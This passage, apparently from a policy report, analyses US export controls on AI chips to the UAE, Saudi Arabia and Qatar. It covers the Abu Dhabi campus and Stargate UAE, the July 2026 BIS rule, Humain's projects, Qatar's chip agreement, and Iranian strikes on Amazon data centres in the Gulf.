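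The best-known number from that week, 500,000 advanced chips a year, came from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' summary, the preliminary agreement would have run for five years. G42 would have received 20%, or 100,000 chips a year, leaving 400,000 for other buyers, mainly American companies operating in the UAE. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the campus deal was still far from final.

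The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year fits the size of the campus. Over five years, it would total 2.5 million chips. If all were Blackwells, they would equal around 6 million H100e, roughly what 5 GW can power. G42's share for a single year would be 250,000 H100e, five times the limit the AI Diffusion Rule had set for the whole country over three years.

In return, the UAE promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Epoch AI puts the cost of the campus's first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, so matching it dollar for dollar would send another $7.6 billion to the United States. That money helps if American developers are short of capital, but it helps less while chips are the bottleneck, because the matching data centre in Texas needs chips too.

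### Stargate UAE

The 1 GW data centre is called Stargate UAE, after OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and the software company Oracle are to operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). At the time of the announcement, the partners had agreed on only the first 200 MW.

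Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* identifies OpenAI as the user of the chips and G42 as their likely owner. The reported split of 80% for American companies and 20% for G42 seems to govern who buys chips, so it may not show who uses them. If G42 puts its yearly share into Stargate UAE and rents the chips to OpenAI, an American developer would use the Emirati share as well. G42 would collect the rent and own a very large stock of chips when the lease ended.

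Construction went quickly at first. Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and by November satellite images showed two partly built halls. In December the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). More than 5,000 people were working on the site.

The site did not open in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's entry of 18 November 2026 still listed its current capacity as zero. On 8 December, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). But Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling systems. A delay of a few months is small given that Iran attacked Gulf data centres during 2026. Khazna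 is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate, more than a year late.

With a full set of chips, the first two buildings would provide about 253,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is more than one and a half times the capacity of Helios in Texas, and about 15% of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, with 2 million H100e. It would then have more compute per unit of power because the later buildings would receive newer chips. This projection is based on a November 2025 image that showed no clear sign of work on a third building, and Khazna was only starting to mobilise for the next phase in December 2026.

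### What Washington licensed and what arrived

Chip exports still needed licences under the 2025 framework, and G42 received no approval of its own for six months. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the approval to 19 November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, received permission for the same number. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

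The approval came to about 88,000 H100e, a third of both what the first two Stargate UAE buildings need and the yearly share G42 had reportedly been promised. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) attributes the shortfall to concerns across the American bureaucracy. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges, and the State Department hinted at continuing worries about sensitive technology.

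Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the approvals as part of a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which Washington uses chip sales to build partnerships. The slow licensing fits that description well because each approval renewed Washington's leverage over G42.

Even fewer chips had arrived by mid-2026. In June the UAE's embassy in Washington announced that "the first batch of advanced chips have been delivered", according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The embassy gave no number, and Just Security found none either, so the batch could have been anything from a few thousand chips to most of the 35,000.

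| UAE compute | Approximate size | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full campus | 5 GW, or 6 million H100e with Blackwell chips | Announced |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, or 2 million H100e | Announced; projected for January 2028 |
| First two Stargate UAE buildings | 200 MW, or 253,000 H100e | Built, not yet running |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 chips, or 88,000 H100e | First batch delivered, size unknown |
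| Microsoft's licences of September 2025 | 19,000 H100e | Licensed; deliveries not public |
| Microsoft's earlier licences | 7,000 H100e | Delivered and in use by November 2025 |

The rows overlap, since the campus contains Stargate UAE and G42's licensed chips may go into its first buildings. The table also leaves out other operators, such as Amazon, whose servers in the UAE have been offline since early March 2026. Still, the best-supported figure for chips in use is about a thousandth of the headline figure for the campus.

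### The text of the July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which concern chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and into A:5 with longstanding American allies. It published the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register four days later.

That move alone would have put local companies in the same position as companies in India, which generally need no licence for AI chips. BIS therefore added a provision that keeps the licence requirement for the UAE by name but waives it when the final recipient and "all end users" are on an approved list.

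| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other state-owned companies, and contractors of government agencies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |
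| Any other local company | Yes, unless BIS adds it to the list |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |

An ordinary company in Dubai is therefore worse off than one in Johor or Mumbai, even though the UAE now has favoured status and Malaysia does not. But the companies that matter most for the 5 GW campus are all on the list. BIS set no limit on how many chips they can buy, and the reported figure of 500,000 a year does not appear in the rule.

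Companies outside the list can apply to join it. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, so the list could grow quickly.

BIS also made the UAE eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for sensitive goods such as military items and some satellites. It is open to government agencies and the eight American companies, which might need it for thermal cameras to guard their data centres, for example. G42 and Core42 can't use it because their approval covers only AI chips and related computing equipment. This limit suggests that officials still distinguished between the Emirati state and its AI company.

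BIS stated that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE, but it did not exempt MGX from licences. The waiver depends only on who receives and uses the chips, so MGX could apparently pay for a shipment to G42 or OpenAI without a licence. The promise of favourable review matters if MGX wants to receive chips itself.

### The administration's reasons

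The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule mostly on grounds of defence and trade. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, under Biden, and the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also cited Emirati investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and noted that the UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

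These reasons explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but they do much less to explain why the reward should include unlimited chips for G42. On that point, BIS relied on the country's strategic trade controls, its commitment to prevent diversion, and the American export control officer stationed there. BIS also acknowledged that illicit procurement networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and its busy ports.

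Another stated aim was to give trusted recipients chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but nothing in the rule enforces this. Sellers do not have to certify that American customers come first, although they must for H200 sales to China. G42's place on the list also does not depend on the matching investments. The US government can still hold the UAE to its promise through diplomacy or by amending the list.

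### How much oversight remains

The sharpest criticism of the rule comes from Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who argue in Just Security that G42 can now buy "millions of AI chips" without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that the rule removed limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE. Law firms that advise exporters stress that BIS approves recipients by name and that its controls on end uses and end users remain in force. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, has said that the decision will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

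The rule's text supports the critics on the security conditions in G42's case. The November 2025 conditions were attached to export approvals, and new shipments to G42 need no approval. The rule does not replace those conditions. It sets no cybersecurity standard and requires no site inspections or regular reports on where the chips are. It also does not address chips that had already arrived, so it is less clear whether the old conditions still apply to them.

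Only G42 and Core42 have this freedom, so the critics go too far when they extend it to "state-backed Emirati companies like G42". BIS expressly left out state-owned corporations, and any other Emirati company that wants to build a cluster must still apply for a licence or a place on the list. The lawyers are right to emphasise which companies are named, although this makes little practical difference as long as G42 builds nearly everything. "Millions" refers to the number of chips the rules allow. Nvidia would still have to supply them during a shortage, and Khazna would need data-centre space and power for them.

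Remote access is more difficult because it depends on what "all end users" means. If a Chinese company that rents chips from Core42 counts as an end user, the waiver does not apply, because the company isn't on the list. But the regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported goods. A remote tenant uses the chips but never receives them, and BIS has generally treated such rentals as a service rather than an export. Counting remote tenants as end users would also leave the campus with little purpose. Both governments promoted it as a way to serve the Global South, but under that reading Core42 could not rent its licence-free chips even to an Egyptian bank.

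The narrow reading is therefore more plausible, and it supports the critics. Licences were Washington's main tool for limiting Chinese tenants in the UAE, and G42 no longer needs one. The remaining end-use controls are not a substitute, because they don't cover ordinary commercial training by a Chinese developer. That was the position in July 2026, before the new US curbs of November.

Other restraints on G42 survived. Its contract with Microsoft still requires customer checks, and the May 2025 framework still reserves the campus for American hyperscalers and approved providers. In February 2026 G42 announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" for protecting American chips, as part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. The Senate Banking Democrats object that this lets G42 help write the standards that others will use to judge it. Washington has leverage over all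 these promises, but they are weaker than licence conditions because an official can no longer hold back the next shipment by leaving an application unanswered.

The risk also differs from one data centre to another. If OpenAI rents all of Stargate UAE, no capacity is left for a Chinese tenant. The risk is greater for chips that Core42 rents out to customers it chooses. In 2025 G42 reportedly sought a share of 100,000 Blackwell chips a year. If Chinese developers gained the use of a tenth of those, they would add 25,000 H100e a year. That would be useful to one company, but it is small next to the roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that Washington had approved for sale to China by May 2026. Access to a larger number of later, faster chips would matter more.

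Just Security also argues that the United States received little in return, since the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments. The official documents support this, since BIS reported only that the UAE had reaffirmed a year-old investment promise. The critics do mention one possible concession, that G42 may become an American company.

Washington can also withdraw this status. BIS issued the rule without public comment and put it into effect the same day, and it could remove a company from the list just as quickly. Removal would stop new deliveries but leave installed chips in place, so G42 has an incentive to import as many as it can while the list remains in force. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the same treatment, and each new exception would make the first more awkward to withdraw.

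### The Trump family's Emirati investors

Critics also point to a business deal with Trump's family to explain the generous terms. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump and his sons had founded the company with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, relying mainly on the Wall Street Journal, report that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao, the head of G42, joined World Liberty's board.

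MGX then used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a transaction World Liberty announced in May 2025. A stablecoin's issuer holds reserves to keep the coin's value at one dollar and can earn interest on them. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% yield on $2 billion would generate $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

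The Senate Democrats list ten decisions that benefited the UAE between March 2025 and February 2026, including the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the November chip approval, and describe a possible "pay to play" scheme. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale of the stake.

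The payments are well documented, but the evidence that they bought anything rests on timing. Some items on the list support the charge only weakly. The Diffusion Rule applied to most of the world, and Nvidia and several friendly governments wanted it withdrawn. The November approval gave Humain as many chips as G42, so an Emirati investment cannot be the whole explanation. The July rule is stronger evidence because it singled out the UAE and named one investment firm, MGX. The war with Iran accounts for the favour to the UAE, but neither the rule nor the press release gives a reason for the sentence about MGX.

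The financial tie matters for the balance of compute whether or not it influenced a decision, because chip policy that looks like a private favour is easier for a later administration to cancel. Abu Dhabi has to plan for that, and might import chips quickly or maintain alternatives in other countries. MGX has already invested in a data centre near Paris built around the French AI developer Mistral.

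### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 remain on the list until 6 April 2027. According to the rule's preamble, they must apply for a new authorisation if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The binding text is slightly stricter, because it ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS issues a further notice. They would therefore need BIS to act even if they had become U.S. companies.

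BIS did not define a "U.S. company". It described the eight American firms on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", a term that a G42 office in Delaware or Texas might nominally satisfy. Emirati officials have reportedly gone further and promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". A few days after the rule appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. By early December, four months before the deadline, G42 had apparently not announced a sale.

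The effect of any sale will depend on its terms. If American shareholders appointed the board and could dismiss the management, US courts and regulators would have power over G42 that no export licence gave them, and its compute would belong much more firmly to the US bloc. If they bought 51% of the shares but Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, stayed in charge, G42 would qualify as American-owned but remain under his direction. In both cases, the data centres would be in Abu Dhabi, using Emirati land and electricity.

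## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: large plans and smaller deliveries

Saudi Arabia and Qatar still import AI chips under the system that the UAE left in July 2026. Both are in Country Group D:4, so every buyer there needs a US licence for advanced chips. Each country has built its plans around a state-backed company. Saudi Arabia's, Humain, has announced several gigawatts of data centres, but the only approval the US has made public for it covers 35,000 chips. Qatar started later, and in November 2026 the US promised it up to 300,000 chips, although it has few data centres to house them.

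### Humain and its owners

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025, shortly before Donald Trump visited Riyadh. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power through a service called Humain Cloud, and develops AI models, including an Arabic one called ALLaM.

PIF no longer owns all of Humain. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, reports that the oil company Aramco has completed its purchase of 49%, leaving PIF with 51%. The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so the sale hardly changes who directs Humain. But it gives Humain a large domestic customer, because Aramco plans to use Humain's data centres for industrial work.

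Humain wants 3 GW of capacity by 2030. The first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus cost an estimated $7.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, and at that price 3 GW would cost about $114 billion. Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash would pay for less than 70 MW. Humain therefore depends on loans, partners and tenants, and its 3 GW target is more an ambition than a funded programme.

### From 18,000 chips to 600,000

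Humain's first plans were fairly small. In May 2025 Nvidia said Humain would build up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips. Saudi Arabia also announced deals with Amazon and with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, called the kingdom's AI strategy "somewhat more modest" than the UAE's and said it focused on domestic uses.

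The plans grew sharply in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made his first visit to the United States since 2018. Humain announced a joint project with Elon Musk's AI company xAI and a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, more than 30 times the first order. A Reuters story carried by the American radio station KFGO described the 600,000 chips as a planned purchase. EconoTimes describes the plan more loosely, as up to 600,000 chips "or AI infrastructure technologies" across Saudi Arabia and the United States. If all the chips were Blackwells, they would equal about 1.5 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, though Saudi Arabia would host only part of that.

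The clearest evidence of running compute involves AMD's chips. At the end of August 2026, AMD, Humain and Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, announced that a system of MI355X chips was live. It serves customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*, but its size is not public. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the companies plan up to 250 MW more from 2027, as part of a joint venture that aims for 1 GW by 2030.

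Amazon is building a cloud region, a group of data centres that lets customers keep their data in the country, in Saudi Arabia. *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, puts the investment at $5.3 billion and the opening in December 2026. The investment is a poor measure of the region's AI compute because a cloud region also contains many ordinary servers.

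### The Neom campus and other sites

Humain's best-known site is at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW there. In October 2026 they signed a preliminary agreement with Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, which would take up to half of that capacity. The site is expected to open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

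Arab News puts the full size of the Oxagon campus at 360 MW, while MEED puts it at 1.5 GW. The smaller figure may describe an early phase. Only the first 100 MW is known to be under construction.

Two other projects are at an earlier stage. A 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion to build, was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain has also hired a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contract is for "early contractor involvement", which usually means the builder helps with planning before the parties settle the final design and price. The campus alone would be twice Humain's target for 2030 and larger than the one in Abu Dhabi.

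| Saudi compute | Size | Stage | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's 6 GW campus | 6 GW | Early planning with a contractor | September 2026 |
| Humain's overall target | 3 GW by 2030 | Announced | November 2026 |
| Nvidia plan, including US sites | Up to 600,000 chips | Announced | November 2025 |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Announced, except for the live system below | August 2026 |
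| Riyadh data centre | 100 MW | Out to tender | October 2026 |
| First part of Oxagon | 100 MW | Under construction, to open from late 2027 | October 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Announced, mostly subject to final agreements | October 2026 |
| Humain's US approval | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, about 88,000 H100e | Licensed, deliveries not public | November 2025 |
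| AMD MI355X system | Not public | Running | August 2026 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some megawatts twice. For example, the Nvidia expansion could go into one of the sites in the table, and the AMD chips may have used up part of the US approval.

Humain is also borrowing to build power infrastructure for far more chips than the loan would buy. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A technology blog, Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), divides this into $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 GW. The estimate for chips is plausible. Reuters valued 35,000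 Blackwells at roughly $1 billion, so $293 million would buy about 10,000, which would need around 24 MW at Humain's own ratio of 2.3 kW per chip.

Nexithon Technologies interprets the split as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that Humain can build a substation without US approval but needs a US licence for the chips, so it makes sense to prepare the power supply first and borrow for chips in smaller amounts.

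### An American tenant in a Saudi data centre

The 84 MW expansion of October 2026 shows how an American company could use compute that belongs to a Gulf state. It has three parts:

- 14 MW of Blackwell chips, about 6,000 of them, which Humain planned to start installing in the fourth quarter of 2026.
- 50 MW of the newer Rubin chips for an unnamed US customer, with a target date of June 2027.
- 20 MW of Rubin chips for Humain Cloud, with a target date of July or August 2027.

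The 70 MW of Rubin systems would contain about 21,000 chips, so the American customer's share would be roughly 15,000. Even if each were only as fast as a Blackwell, that share would equal more than 37,000 H100e, about a fifth the size of Helios in Texas.

Humain would operate and probably own the chips, although the terms are not public. With an American company as the tenant, this part of the compute would serve the US bloc until the contract ended. After a five-year contract, the chips would be too old for most frontier training but still useful for running models, and Humain could look for another tenant within any limits set by its licence.

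The phrase "US customer" does not identify who will end up using the chips. An AI developer will probably use them itself, but a cloud company may rent them out again to users in almost any country. Nebius's users at Oxagon could also be almost anywhere, since its business is renting compute to others.

The November 2025 approval also probably does not cover the whole expansion. Washington limited it to chips with the combined computing power of 35,000 GB300s. The 6,000 Blackwells would use about 6,000 of that allowance, leaving 29,000 for the 21,000 Rubins. That is enough only if a Rubin is no more than 1.4 times as fast as a GB300, but Blackwell was about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. With a similar gain, the Rubins alone would count as more than 50,000 GB300s. The 18,000-chip supercomputer that Humain announced in 2025 would also need part of the allowance.

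Humain or its American customer will therefore probably need another licence before mid-2027. One of them may already have it without the public knowing, since BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential.

### Licence conditions and Chinese suppliers

Very little is public about what Humain had to promise to get its 35,000 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce set the same security and reporting requirements as it did for G42, but has not published them. It said its Bureau of Industry and Security was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that officials were still working out at least some of the details when they announced the approval.

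Soliman calls the requirements a "vague mandate" and wants Washington to publish them as a guide for later Gulf exports. Publication would also help outsiders judge where the compute goes. They currently can't tell whether Humain Cloud may rent chips to a Chinese company, whether BIS sees a list of Humain Cloud's customers, or what happens if Humain breaks the rules.

When the Commerce Department announced the Qatari agreement of November 2026, it compared the deal to "prior deals with other countries in the region" and listed rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks. The comparison could mean that Humain has to follow similar rules, or only that the earlier deals had strict requirements of some kind.

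The department's statement on Humain did not mention Huawei or any other Chinese supplier, so any promise Humain has made about them is not part of the published terms. G42, by contrast, publicly announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Still, the AI chips and networking equipment in Humain's main announced projects come from Nvidia, AMD and Cisco, and the BIS warning of May 2025 about advanced Chinese chips gives Humain a legal reason to avoid Huawei's. But even a firm promise about suppliers would not stop Humain from renting American chips to a Chinese developer.

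### Whether Riyadh has the UAE's status

The July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE, and by early December BIS had apparently issued nothing similar for Saudi Arabia. There is no public record of a formal Saudi request for the same status, although critics of the UAE rule expected one.

Saudi Arabia also seems to be less involved in Washington's AI alliances than its neighbours. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an accord on protecting AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) lists Israel, the UAE and Qatar as signatories from the region, but not Saudi Arabia. The declaration mainly sets out a common understanding and proposes working groups, so Riyadh loses no chips by staying out. Saudi Arabia's absence is weak evidence about the licences, but it is consistent with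 Washington supplying the country case by case.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar received a much larger public commitment eight days later. On 23 November the Commerce Department announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" under which it will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The department values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported that the two countries also signed a memorandum that extends to critical minerals.

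Qai belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. In December 2025, Qai announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure partnership with the investment company Brookfield, according to *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx. Qai also plans a data centre in Britain, on the estate of the Drax power station. Chips there would not count towards the agreement's 300,000, which covers only exports to Qatar, so Qai could own more compute than the agreement suggests.

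Qai is at an early stage in Qatar. In October 2026 it was installing AI chips with the Qatari data centre operator MEEZA (Gulf Times, *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services*, 2026), but the number of chips is not public. iFynx found no confirmed sale under the new agreement by 7 December and noted that Qatar has far fewer data centres than Saudi Arabia or the UAE. At Humain's ratios of power to chips, 300,000 Blackwells would need about 700 MW and 300,000 Rubins about 1 GW. Qatar would have to build close to the full capacity of Stargate UAE in two years to use its whole allowance by the end of 2028.

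The agreement is a promise to issue licences, so it falls between the announced and licensed stages. The Commerce Department "has agreed to authorize" the exports, which suggests that individual shipments still need approval. BIS will monitor compliance with the security rules.

*Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (Dow Jones, via Morningstar, 2026) compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 approved for each of Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. This makes Qatar look more favoured than it is, because each 2025 approval was for a single company. The closest Qatari equivalent is Qai's 100,000, about three times as many. The UAE's G42 has had no numerical limit since July.

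According to the same story, the other 200,000 chips are going to data centres that American companies own, but the Commerce Department wrote that American companies would *operate* the centres. Under the department's wording, a Qatari fund could own the buildings, and perhaps the chips, and collect the rent. However, the operator matters more than the owner for keeping out Chinese tenants.

### What Washington has not published about Qatar

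The Commerce Department has said what its security rules will cover but not what they will require. A rule on remote access could ban Chinese customers, limit how much compute they may rent, or only require the operator to report them, and these options would lead to very different amounts of leakage. The department has also not said which American companies will run the data centres, how many chips may arrive each year, or whether Qatar must invest a matching sum in the United States. It mentioned the $1.2 trillion economic partnership of May 2025 but did not make the chips conditional on it.

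Humain's limit is measured in GB300 equivalents, so faster chips use it up sooner, while Qatar's is measured in "advanced chips", with no public conversion. If BIS counts all of these chips equally, Qatar can get more compute from the same allowance by waiting for newer models. Its 300,000 chips would provide about 750,000 H100e if they were Blackwells and 1.5 million if they were twice as fast, as much as Humain's entire 600,000-chip plan would provide with Blackwells.

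### How the two cases differ from the UAE

The US government can still refuse a licence for chip shipments to Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so it has more control over them than over shipments to G42. American cloud companies also face more paperwork outside the UAE, since Microsoft, for example, can import chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one for Riyadh. Qatar can plan around a public ceiling through 2028, whereas Humain has to negotiate without one.

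The UAE is well ahead of Saudi Arabia in construction. Khazna has finished two buildings for 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, while the first 100 MW at Saudi Arabia's Oxagon site will start to open about a year later. Saudi Arabia has a live AMD system, whereas Stargate UAE was still not running in early December. But outsiders cannot tell which country has more AI compute in use, because there is no public figure for the AMD system's size. Qatar is behind both, and its schedule also depends on whether investors are willing to build large data centres in the Gulf after Iran's attacks.

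The largest difference from the UAE may be who uses the chips. OpenAI is the expected user of Stargate UAE, so one known American developer would take most of the new Emirati compute. Humain's customers are more mixed. The October deals assign 50 MW to an American company, 50 MW to Nebius and 20 MW to Humain Cloud, and Aramco will also want capacity. In Qatar, American operators would run two thirds of the chips, but they could serve customers from many countries.

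Soliman argues that the United States must build more compute with partners abroad to "outscale China", and treats the Gulf as the main place to do it. That argument works well for the 50 MW with an American tenant, but less well for Humain Cloud and Qai's 100,000 chips, which Saudi and Qatari companies can rent to customers they choose. Neither the companies nor the US government has published the rules for those rentals.

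## Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

During the war with Iran in 2026, Iranian drones and missiles damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering some of its customers' data. Iran also threatened the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which was still under construction and apparently was not hit directly.

### From the first strikes to the July attacks

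The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, according to AGSI. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began reporting outages in the UAE and Bahrain. Around 60 services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

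Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that it then acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

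In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The location wasn't public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war.

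Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed in July, according to Just Security. The IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran has reason to exaggerate, but the damage in Bahrain did grow over the year. Amazon reported one affected facility in early March and damage at several sites by September.

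### What Amazon lost

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate sites that back each other up. The UAE region has three. This works well against a fire or a local power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the March strikes disabled two of the three zones at once and broke customers' standard recovery plans.

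| Amazon site | Early March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Running, with some indirect faults | No permanent loss announced |
| UAE, zone 2 | Badly impaired | Data held only there is unrecoverable |
| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired | Recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain region | One facility damaged | Offline; data held only there is unrecoverable |

The March column is based on Amazon's statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon also reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. The September column is based on Haranas and on InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

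One of Amazon's three UAE zones stayed online in March, but it evidently could not replace the other two. On 30 April Amazon said that both regions still could not support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

In its 15 September update, Amazon said it was replacing the affected infrastructure and would report on the restoration of services "in the coming months". By early December, nine months after the first strikes, it had apparently not announced a return to normal service in either country.

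Most customers had restored their operations by then, using backups or copies in other AWS regions. An AI developer could move its models and data out of the Gulf in the same way, but it would also need chips to run them on, and few are idle during a shortage. The strikes on Amazon probably destroyed little AI compute, since the Bahrain region opened in 2019 and the UAE region in 2022, before most of the AI buildout. There is no public count of the AI chips in either region. Once the first two buildings of Stargate UAE are full, a successful attack on them could disable about 253,000 H100e.

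### The cost of building in a war zone

Before the war, the UAE's main advantage was speed. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that building and running a 100 MW data centre costs about the same there as in the United States, and that American energy is cheaper. But that comparison leaves out how long it takes to connect a large site to the grid.

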